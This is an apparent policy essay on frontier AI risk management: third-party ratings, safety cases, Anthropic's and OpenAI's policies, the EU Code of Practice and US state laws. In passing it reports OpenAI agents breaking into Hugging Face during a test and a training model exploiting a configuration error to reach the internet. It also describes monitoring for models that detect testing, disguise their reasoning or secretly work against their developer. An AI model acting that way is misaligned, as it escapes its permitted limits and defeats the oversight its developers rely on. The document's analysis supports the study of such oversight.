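SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes. The scores show no sign of blatant favouritism, since G42 got only 24 percent overall and 18 percent for risk analysis, the area SaferAI cares about most. Removing G42 would also barely change the headline results. The median would still be 18 percent, and the score for the best existing practices combined would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points.

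The conflict of interest would remain even if every score were fair. SaferAI wrote the standard, so a company that takes its advice is likely to score better, which gives companies a reason to seek that advice. SaferAI could have asked another group to score G42 or left the company out of the ranking.

Other assessors have similar conflicts. Elon Musk, whose company xAI appears in the Future of Life Institute's index, was an early supporter of the institute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. GovAI advises companies on their safety policies, though it left the grading to others. UC Berkeley, whose researchers write guidance for developers, also assessed the risk management of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The people who know enough to grade a safety framework are often the people companies ask to help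 write one. A regulator with its own specialists would have less of a conflict and could demand the internal records that none of these assessors used.

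## What developers took up: safety cases and risk reports

A safety framework covers all of a company's models. For individual systems, dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), whose five authors all worked at GovAI, proposed that AI developers write them too. By late 2026, OpenAI required safety cases for much of its research, and Anthropic had committed to regular risk reports, which serve part of the same purpose.

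### Where safety cases come from

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies traditionally showed that a system was safe by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without assessing the safety of its system as a whole. Regulators began asking instead for a safety case, an argument that the system is safe. For nuclear plants, railways, and onshore and offshore petrochemical installations, a regulator may have to approve the safety case before the company can build or operate. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys, and aerospace companies and makers of self-driving cars also write them.

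Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the company persuades them otherwise. In a safety case, the company therefore has to explain why the test results mean the system is safe enough, not just list the completed tests.

Buhl and colleagues thought this suited AI because nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe, and developers know more about their models than regulators do. But each review depends on the regulator's judgement, so two similar companies may get different decisions. Safety cases can also be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for the public to check whether the regulator was too lenient. Buhl and colleagues suggested that regulators could replace safety cases with fixed rules as the methods for a given level of capability become established.

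### A small example

A safety case has an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws, and argues that the model is not good enough to help criminals attack hospitals. This is called an inability argument. With invented evidence, the case might look like this:

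| Part of the case | What the developer states | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering the model online for a year creates no unacceptable risk of a major attack on a hospital | The four claims below |
| Threat | The model would add little risk unless it could break into a hospital network unaided | Analysis by outside security specialists |
| Ability | The model cannot do this | It failed all 60 attempts on a simulated network |
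| Testing | The tests brought out the model's full ability | Testers gave it attackers' tools and trained it further on hacking |
| Margin | Users will not get much more out of it within a year | It also failed an easier version of the task |
| Assumptions | Nobody steals the model, and the company does not train it much further | The company writes a new case if either changes |

The top claim depends on all four supporting claims. If criminals could do serious damage by using the model only to write convincing emails to hospital staff, the claim about the threat would be false, and the 60 failures would not matter.

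The failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts would fail 60 in a row in about one of every 20 such tests. An attacker who tried 50 times with that model would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To be equally confident that the success rate is below 0.1 percent, the developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row. At a 0.1 percent success rate, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

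If the developer is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 81 percent sure (0.95⁴) that all four are true. If one is false, the model may still be safe, but the safety case no longer shows that it is. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim and in the conclusion.

This matters most when the objective is strict. In their own sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least one in 10 million (10⁻⁷) of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the developer's argument is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the yearly chance of such an event is one in 1,000:

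0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵, or 100 times the limit

To meet the limit, the developer would have to be wrong less than once in 10,000 such arguments. It is hard to see how tests on a model could justify that much confidence. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration and do not claim it would be sound.

The example also departs from ordinary safety engineering. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions in which it will operate. They then usually look for harm from its intended use, not from deliberate misuse. A frontier model may operate almost anywhere, and misuse is one of its main dangers.

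### When a model is capable enough to be dangerous

Inability arguments stop working once a model has the dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues describe three other arguments: that outside measures prevent the model from causing serious harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not. In 2024 they found no well-established method for supporting any of these.

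In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer with such evidence can hardly base a safety case on the claim that its model is incapable of cyberattacks.

GovAI and others brought safety cases to AI. Buhl and colleagues took these kinds of argument from a paper that Clymer and three co-authors had published earlier in 2024. They also said that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already interested in safety cases. Buhl and Schuett, a GovAI co-author, were then working with Geoffrey Irving of AISI and four others on a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

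The template is documented as joint work with AISI, a government body that does not set binding rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI offers to help developers establish good practice that could later inform technical standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

### Arguing for a decision already made

A company usually writes a safety case for something it wants to do, such as release a model, so its staff may collect whatever supports the release and stop looking for reasons against it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics have long said safety cases give false assurance. They cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service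 must be safe.

There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, one of the researchers who pointed this out, has since started working on AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reconsider the foundations of safety cases for frontier models.

Buhl and colleagues' main remedy is a capable reviewer who did not write the case. Inside a company, different teams would write, review and challenge it, similar to the three lines of defence that Schuett had recommended. Outsiders could repeat some of the tests or review the whole document. A regulator could also commission a "risk case", in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous. In the hospital example, the third party would look for a method of attack that the developer had not considered.

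These remedies work only if reviewers can recognise a good argument. Westover (2026) doubts that they can in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

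Buhl and colleagues agree that the methods are missing, but argue instead that a developer that cannot produce an adequate case for an advanced model should not deploy it. That is the right rule, but Westover better predicts what will happen wherever the company chooses its own reviewers and decides for itself what counts as adequate.

Westover also objects that a review before deployment may come too late. Thieves could steal a company's research advances and use them to cause harm even if the company never released a dangerous model. Buhl and colleagues used deployment as their main example, but advised developers to start the safety case early in development and said it could help them decide whether to begin a training run.

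### What the top claim should measure

A safety case needs a standard for "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues accepted that early cases would use capability thresholds and hoped that later ones would measure risk directly. The Frontier Model Forum took a similar position in its February 2025 brief. It said risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm but too hard to implement for now. It called capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, and considered outcome-based thresholds, such as Meta's, promising.

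The brief is the clearest sign that developers' representatives used the researchers' work. Two of its eight footnotes cite GovAI's 2024 paper on risk thresholds, one of them for the definition, and a third cites another paper co-written by Koessler. But the Forum left out the central step of GovAI's compromise, in which a company derives its capability thresholds from a stated level of tolerable harm. Without that step, a safety case can show that a model is below the threshold but not that the threshold is set at the right level. Buhl and colleagues had asked developers to justify the threshold too.

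### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

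Anthropic's new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers. Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions. Outside reviewers would see a version with few or no redactions, according to the company's announcement, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering.

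Parts of this match what the researchers wanted. Buhl and colleagues had asked for outside review and for documents that developers keep up to date. On 29 April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. This reduces the danger that managers will pick a friendly reviewer, though the company still makes the choice. SaferAI's founder had urged companies in 2023 to say what regulation would be enough, and the policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry.

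Risk reports differ from safety cases mainly in how they affect release decisions. GovAI wanted developers to commit to not deploying future models until a safety case had passed internal review. A requirement to report every few months does not by itself make any release depend on the report. Anthropic had earlier come closer to GovAI's idea. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' 2025 policies, quotes Anthropic's promise to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

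That promise also makes it harder to credit GovAI with the risk reports, because Anthropic's policy already included something similar. Outside review and regular reporting are also common in other industries, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of influence.

Reactions to the lost commitment differed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

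Outsiders can check a fixed promise, and they have much less to check when a company leaves itself free to decide later, though GovAI is right that a promise the company would not keep protects nobody. Anthropic did later decide, without being bound to, to delay pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, and said that the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Nobody outside the company could have required that delay or predicted its length.

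By July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy, which kept the sections on risk reports, external review and competitors.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI started using safety cases after a series of accidents. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

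During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

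Many of the guidelines concern evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several:

- Developers should check training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them.
- They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this passes a set level.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
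- Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the isolated environment that is meant to contain it.
- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines also provide for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and work out why.

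The pre-mortem is an internal version of GovAI's risk case, and the vetoes match GovAI's advice to have other people review what one team has written. OpenAI also went further than GovAI's main example by starting with training. But all three managers with a veto work for OpenAI, and a head of research may be judging a run he is responsible for. His veto is therefore a weaker check than it appears, although he cannot force the run through against the other two.

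In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Neither he nor the two news reports mention a numerical limit on harm, which SaferAI and GovAI had wanted.

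OpenAI's introduction to the guidelines refers to aviation and nuclear power but names no researchers. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that emerging national and international standards on AI risk, including ISO 42001, inform its approach. The term "safety case" is far older than GovAI's paper, so OpenAI's use of it reveals little about where the company got the idea.

### From guidelines to a requirement

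OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and in November it described how it enforces the new rules. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from a central service, the Control Room, before the model produces any output. If staff or an automated monitor stop the job, the service denies permission, and the output stops within 35 seconds. If the service fails, no model can run, a rule OpenAI was still extending beyond its frontier research.

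The September guidelines covered only training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that a model also needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public release. It describes safety cases as one of its new processes and accepts that the requirements slow its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so this second internal review appears to be optional.

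On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work it said would complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company examining whether its models could secretly work against it. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

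These claims have the structure of a safety case, and much of the rest depends on the claim about detection. If a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of recorded attempts may mean only that nobody noticed them. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. This arrangement is close to the independent review that GovAI recommended, although Mowshowitz points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

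Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Under shared standards, each company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability, as InfoCom reported on 1 December. Altman and Brockman would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. It is also a much less direct measure of a model's potential for harm than the ability to break into a hospital network. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

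## The EU Code of Practice of 2025 and American state laws

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the rules on safety cases and risk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves and can rewrite. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it does not specify how.

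The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool with which companies can show that they meet their legal duties. Developers that do not sign have the same duties but must prove compliance another way. The French law firm UGGC Avocats reports in *AI Act* that the Commission has announced stricter controls for these developers.

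The firm also writes that signing brings a presumption of compliance, as does Henry Papadatos of SaferAI in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Under the Code, however, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could follow every measure and the regulator could still find it non-compliant.

The EU would normally have left such detail to its standards bodies, but they can take years to write standards, and the duties were about to apply. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) describes the Code as a bridge until the standards are ready. Prović works at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

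### Who wrote it

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. More than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive versions. Campos counts four drafts over about ten months and more than ten workshops with developers. METR, the research organisation RAND and all the Western frontier developers took part.

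Nine of the thirteen experts were responsible for the safety chapter. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the final text by one of the nine, lists them by working group:

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

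Anderljung, of GovAI, had co-written its 2024 proposal on risk thresholds. Ziosi, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, later led the 2026 paper on open problems in frontier AI risk management. Their appointments are the best evidence in any of the cases so far that the community had access to the writing of binding rules, because the two were themselves drafters. No one from SaferAI was a chair, and Papadatos gave feedback through the public process, as did more than 1,400 others.

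The list does not show who wrote which sentence. The nine say the text came out of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, so a company's objection may have shaped a measure that resembles GovAI's work as much as Anderljung did.

### From identification to a decision

The safety chapter has ten commitments, and the first four closely follow the cycle of ISO 31000. A developer begins by identifying risks and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Papadatos found that no company's framework covered all four properly in July 2025. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.

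The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It writes scenarios for each risk it identifies, showing how it could cause harm. Campos considers this a major change, because almost every company except Meta had referred only vaguely to dangers such as "bio threats". Outsiders cannot usefully dispute a threshold if they do not know which attack it is meant to prevent.

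The developer then analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model, including with open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It models how the AI could lead to harm and estimates how probable and severe that harm is. SaferAI's numerical models of cyberattacks are meant for these last two steps. Until then, most companies had only compared test scores with capability thresholds.

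The estimate does not have to be a number, however. One of the Code's examples of an adequate estimate combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Campos criticized Anthropic in 2023 for using "unlikely" without a figure, but a company can now use the word in a document for the regulator and be following the Code's example.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must have defined measurable "systemic risk tiers" in advance, with at least one higher than any the model has reached. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps risk acceptable. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

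A developer must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. For example, the developer whose model is good at finding software flaws might set its tier at a 20 percent success rate in breaking into a simulated hospital network. If users of earlier models eventually achieved one and a half times the success rate in the developer's own tests, it should act once its tests show about 13 percent (20 ÷ 1.5).

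### Safeguards, reports and the people responsible

If the risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. The Code lists possible safeguards, such as filters and staged release, but does not require any of them. The developer must show that the safeguards it chooses are robust enough against people trying to get round them.

The Code is more specific about theft, requiring developers to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and capable outsiders not working for a state. It compares such outsiders to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Campos considers this essentially the same as security level 3 on RAND's scale of protection against theft. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to leave insiders out of its own level 3 standard would therefore fall short of the Code's minimum. A model is exempt if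 it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

Before a model goes on the market, the developer normally sends the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the developer justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This makes the report close to a safety case, though it isn't called one. The developer also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can look for signs that a test was badly run. For its most capable models, the developer updates the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

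Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

GovAI's influence is easiest to argue for in the eighth commitment, on who inside the company is responsible. The Code distinguishes four roles:

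- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- *Ownership* belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products.
- *Assurance* belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board on whether the rest is working.

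The last three are the three lines of defence, which Schuett had urged AI developers to adopt and which GovAI's experts had largely endorsed in 2023. Schuett's colleague Anderljung was vice-chair of the working group on internal governance. But banks have used this approach for years, so the drafters could have known of it without GovAI. This commitment surprised Campos most, because it was the biggest change from what companies were doing.

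The commitment is also less strict than it looks. A company has to give internal auditors a role only "if available", and it can comply without the four-part arrangement, though adopting the arrangement means it is presumed compliant. In October 2026 the Commission published a legal reading of the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which includes a detailed checklist for allocating the roles, the area it found most in need of clarification.

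### What the drafters cut

The clearest loss between drafts was protection for whistleblowers. According to Campos, it was in the first three drafts but not the fourth. He suspects pressure from one of the biggest companies but says he is not sure. The final text refers to the EU directive on whistleblowers, which, as Prović points out, probably does not protect employees outside the EU. That would leave out most of the staff who would notice a problem at OpenAI or Anthropic, because they work in the United States.

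Some of the substance remained in a weaker form. Not retaliating against people who inform the authorities is now one of several "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, along with anonymous staff surveys and clear messages from leadership. Campos found the section on culture much weaker than the original and could not see how anyone would enforce it.

The list of compulsory risks also became shorter. The first draft, of November 2024, included large-scale discrimination, which Berkeley's researchers wanted to treat as a possible intolerable risk. Under the final text, discrimination is one of the examples a company must consider when identifying other risks, and the company decides whether it is systemic. The shorter list is easier to defend in a chapter meant for the most capable models, since much weaker systems can discriminate too.

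### Companies still choose the level

The Code partly settles an argument that had run since 2023. Developers must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and define it in measurable terms, but they still choose the level. They must also define the tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add risk estimates, whereas GovAI and SaferAI had wanted developers to start from a tolerable level of harm and derive the capabilities from it.

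One developer could set its highest acceptable success rate on the simulated hospital network at 20 percent and another at 50 percent. Each would have to justify its figure to the AI Office, which is more than the Seoul commitments required, but the officials would have no figure of their own to compare with the developers' figures.

Papadatos accepts this for now. He would prefer regulators to set the limits, as they do in aviation, but thinks limits are hard to define for every risk while the methods are so new. Prović argues more generally that specific rules for a fast-moving technology may be obsolete before anyone applies them. Campos goes further and argues that goals are harder to game than procedures, because a company that meets the letter of a measure while its risks stay unacceptable has still broken the commitment that the measure falls under. He adds that where the Code requires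 "state-of-the-art" methods, the AI Office can raise its expectations as research improves, without a new law.

That last argument is persuasive about methods, but less so about how much risk is acceptable. A better technique for estimating the chance of a hospital attack would let the AI Office estimate how much risk a company is taking, but it wouldn't settle whether the public should accept that risk.

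In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. Deciding what "safe" means or when to stop testing is a choice, not a technical finding, and she argues that companies do not have to disclose it as one. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is somewhat overstated, because the Code requires companies to justify their acceptance criteria and record key decisions. It is fairer as a criticism of what the public is told, because companies publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

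### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act applies only to models on the EU market. Papadatos regards this as a crucial gap, because a company could use a powerful model purely for its own research, and such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk. The Code narrows the gap a little by covering a model's whole life, so a company that plans to sell a model must start complying during development. The company must also tell the AI Office how it expects its models to develop over the next six months. Neither the Act nor the Code covers a model that the company never intends to sell. The Seoul commitments cover such models but have no legal force.

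The nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter for about five to 15 companies. But by Prović's count, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations in training, already covered about 33 models in July 2025, and the chairs cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria so that the AI Office would not spend its time on models nowhere near the frontier.

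### The call for delay and Meta's refusal

Papadatos reports that before the Code appeared, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. The US government had also objected. The Commission did not grant the pause, and the obligations applied from 2 August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The first complaint is partly justified, since words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" leave much to the AI Office's judgment. But refusing to sign does not reduce the uncertainty, because Meta still has to satisfy the same articles of the Act without an agreed way of doing so.

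By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The April list had 28, but the companies that had dropped off were not frontier developers. Seven of the twelve developers that SaferAI graded have signed at least the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other five, Meta, Nvidia, G42, Magic and Naver, have not, nor have any of the large Chinese developers.

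### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models itself and order corrections. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Papadatos doubts that this would deter developers that already spend far more than they earn. The power to take a model off the market is probably the greater threat to them.

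The AI Office used its powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

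Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

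These are early steps. Three European groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that month to ask for the later ones, which range from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs the means to check claims about test results and computing power. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

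Both ideas depend on staff. In July 2025 the nine chairs and vice-chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments.

The office has been interpreting the Code in meetings with the signatories. One meeting covered scenarios of harmful manipulation and forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Another, on 17 July 2026, covered the clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor's model is already as dangerous. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* confirms the subject, and the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports the office's position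 that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

GovAI's researchers had raised the same doubts nine months earlier about such clauses, which they had found in at least six companies' frameworks. Five of those companies have signed the Code. There is no sign that the office relied on GovAI's paper, but the office's position could force more changes to published frameworks than anything else it has done so far.

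### Campos's forecast

In August 2025, Campos expected the Code to have visible effects by mid-2026. He guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75 percent of the commitments by then, and that security was the most likely to be late. He based this partly on conversations with company representatives, who he said gave the Code a far higher priority than the Seoul commitments.

Some changes fit the forecast. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code made covering that risk compulsory. Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 provides for risk reports every three to six months, within the Code's six-month maximum. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. None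 of this proves that the Code caused these changes. Six months is a common interval, and OpenAI was describing its own compliance.

Other changes went the opposite way. Campos had expected companies to state in advance, for every risk, the measured result at which they would stop. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the leading frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels, although it had signed the Code, under which a developer proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. The two are hard to reconcile unless the framework Anthropic sends to the AI Office is stricter than its public policy.

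Companies give the AI Office their frameworks unredacted, and these may well differ from the public versions. Campos himself predicted that risk estimates would not appear in the public summaries, so the 75 percent figure could be right even if outsiders cannot confirm it. On the public evidence, the Code had affected which risks companies cover and how often they report more than what makes them stop. OpenAI made much larger changes in autumn 2026, after its own accidents.

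### California, New York and Illinois

American states have asked less of developers than the EU has. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed.

The California law requires these developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In it, they must describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, take account of national and international standards, and use third parties to assess risks. They do not have to adopt any particular standard or hire an auditor. A company can obey the law by setting a lenient threshold and keeping to it. The fine for breaking its own rules is up to $1 million per violation.

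The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood. The law sets the severity but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", which could mean one in 10 or one in 10,000.

California goes further than the EU in two respects. Its law requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which Papadatos identified as a gap in the Code. It also protects employees who report such risks, a protection that the drafters cut from the Code.

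New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

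The evidence that researchers shaped these laws is weaker than the evidence that they shaped the Code. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, drew on a report by academics whom Newsom had convened. One of the report's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, was also vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter, so the two texts have a personal link, though not through GovAI, SaferAI or Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The duty to publish thresholds resembles what METR proposed in 2023, but by 2025 the largest developers had been publishing theirs for more than a year, and legislators could have taken the idea from them.

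## French and European institutes, standards committees and the joint paper of 2026

Under both the EU Code and the American state laws, developers still decide how much risk to accept. In many older industries, regulators make that decision. For the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and Eva Behrens compared how regulators do this in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation with the AI companies' policies as of October 2024.

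### Lessons from regulated industries

Numerical limits matter in most of the four industries, but regulators use them differently. The US Food and Drug Administration checks food against limits such as acceptable daily intakes for chemicals and maximum pesticide residues. For American reactors, Behrens and Özcan give figures of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. Together, these allow containment to fail in only one core-damage accident in 100. Behrens and Özcan describe both figures as requirements, but the core-damage figure is only a benchmark.

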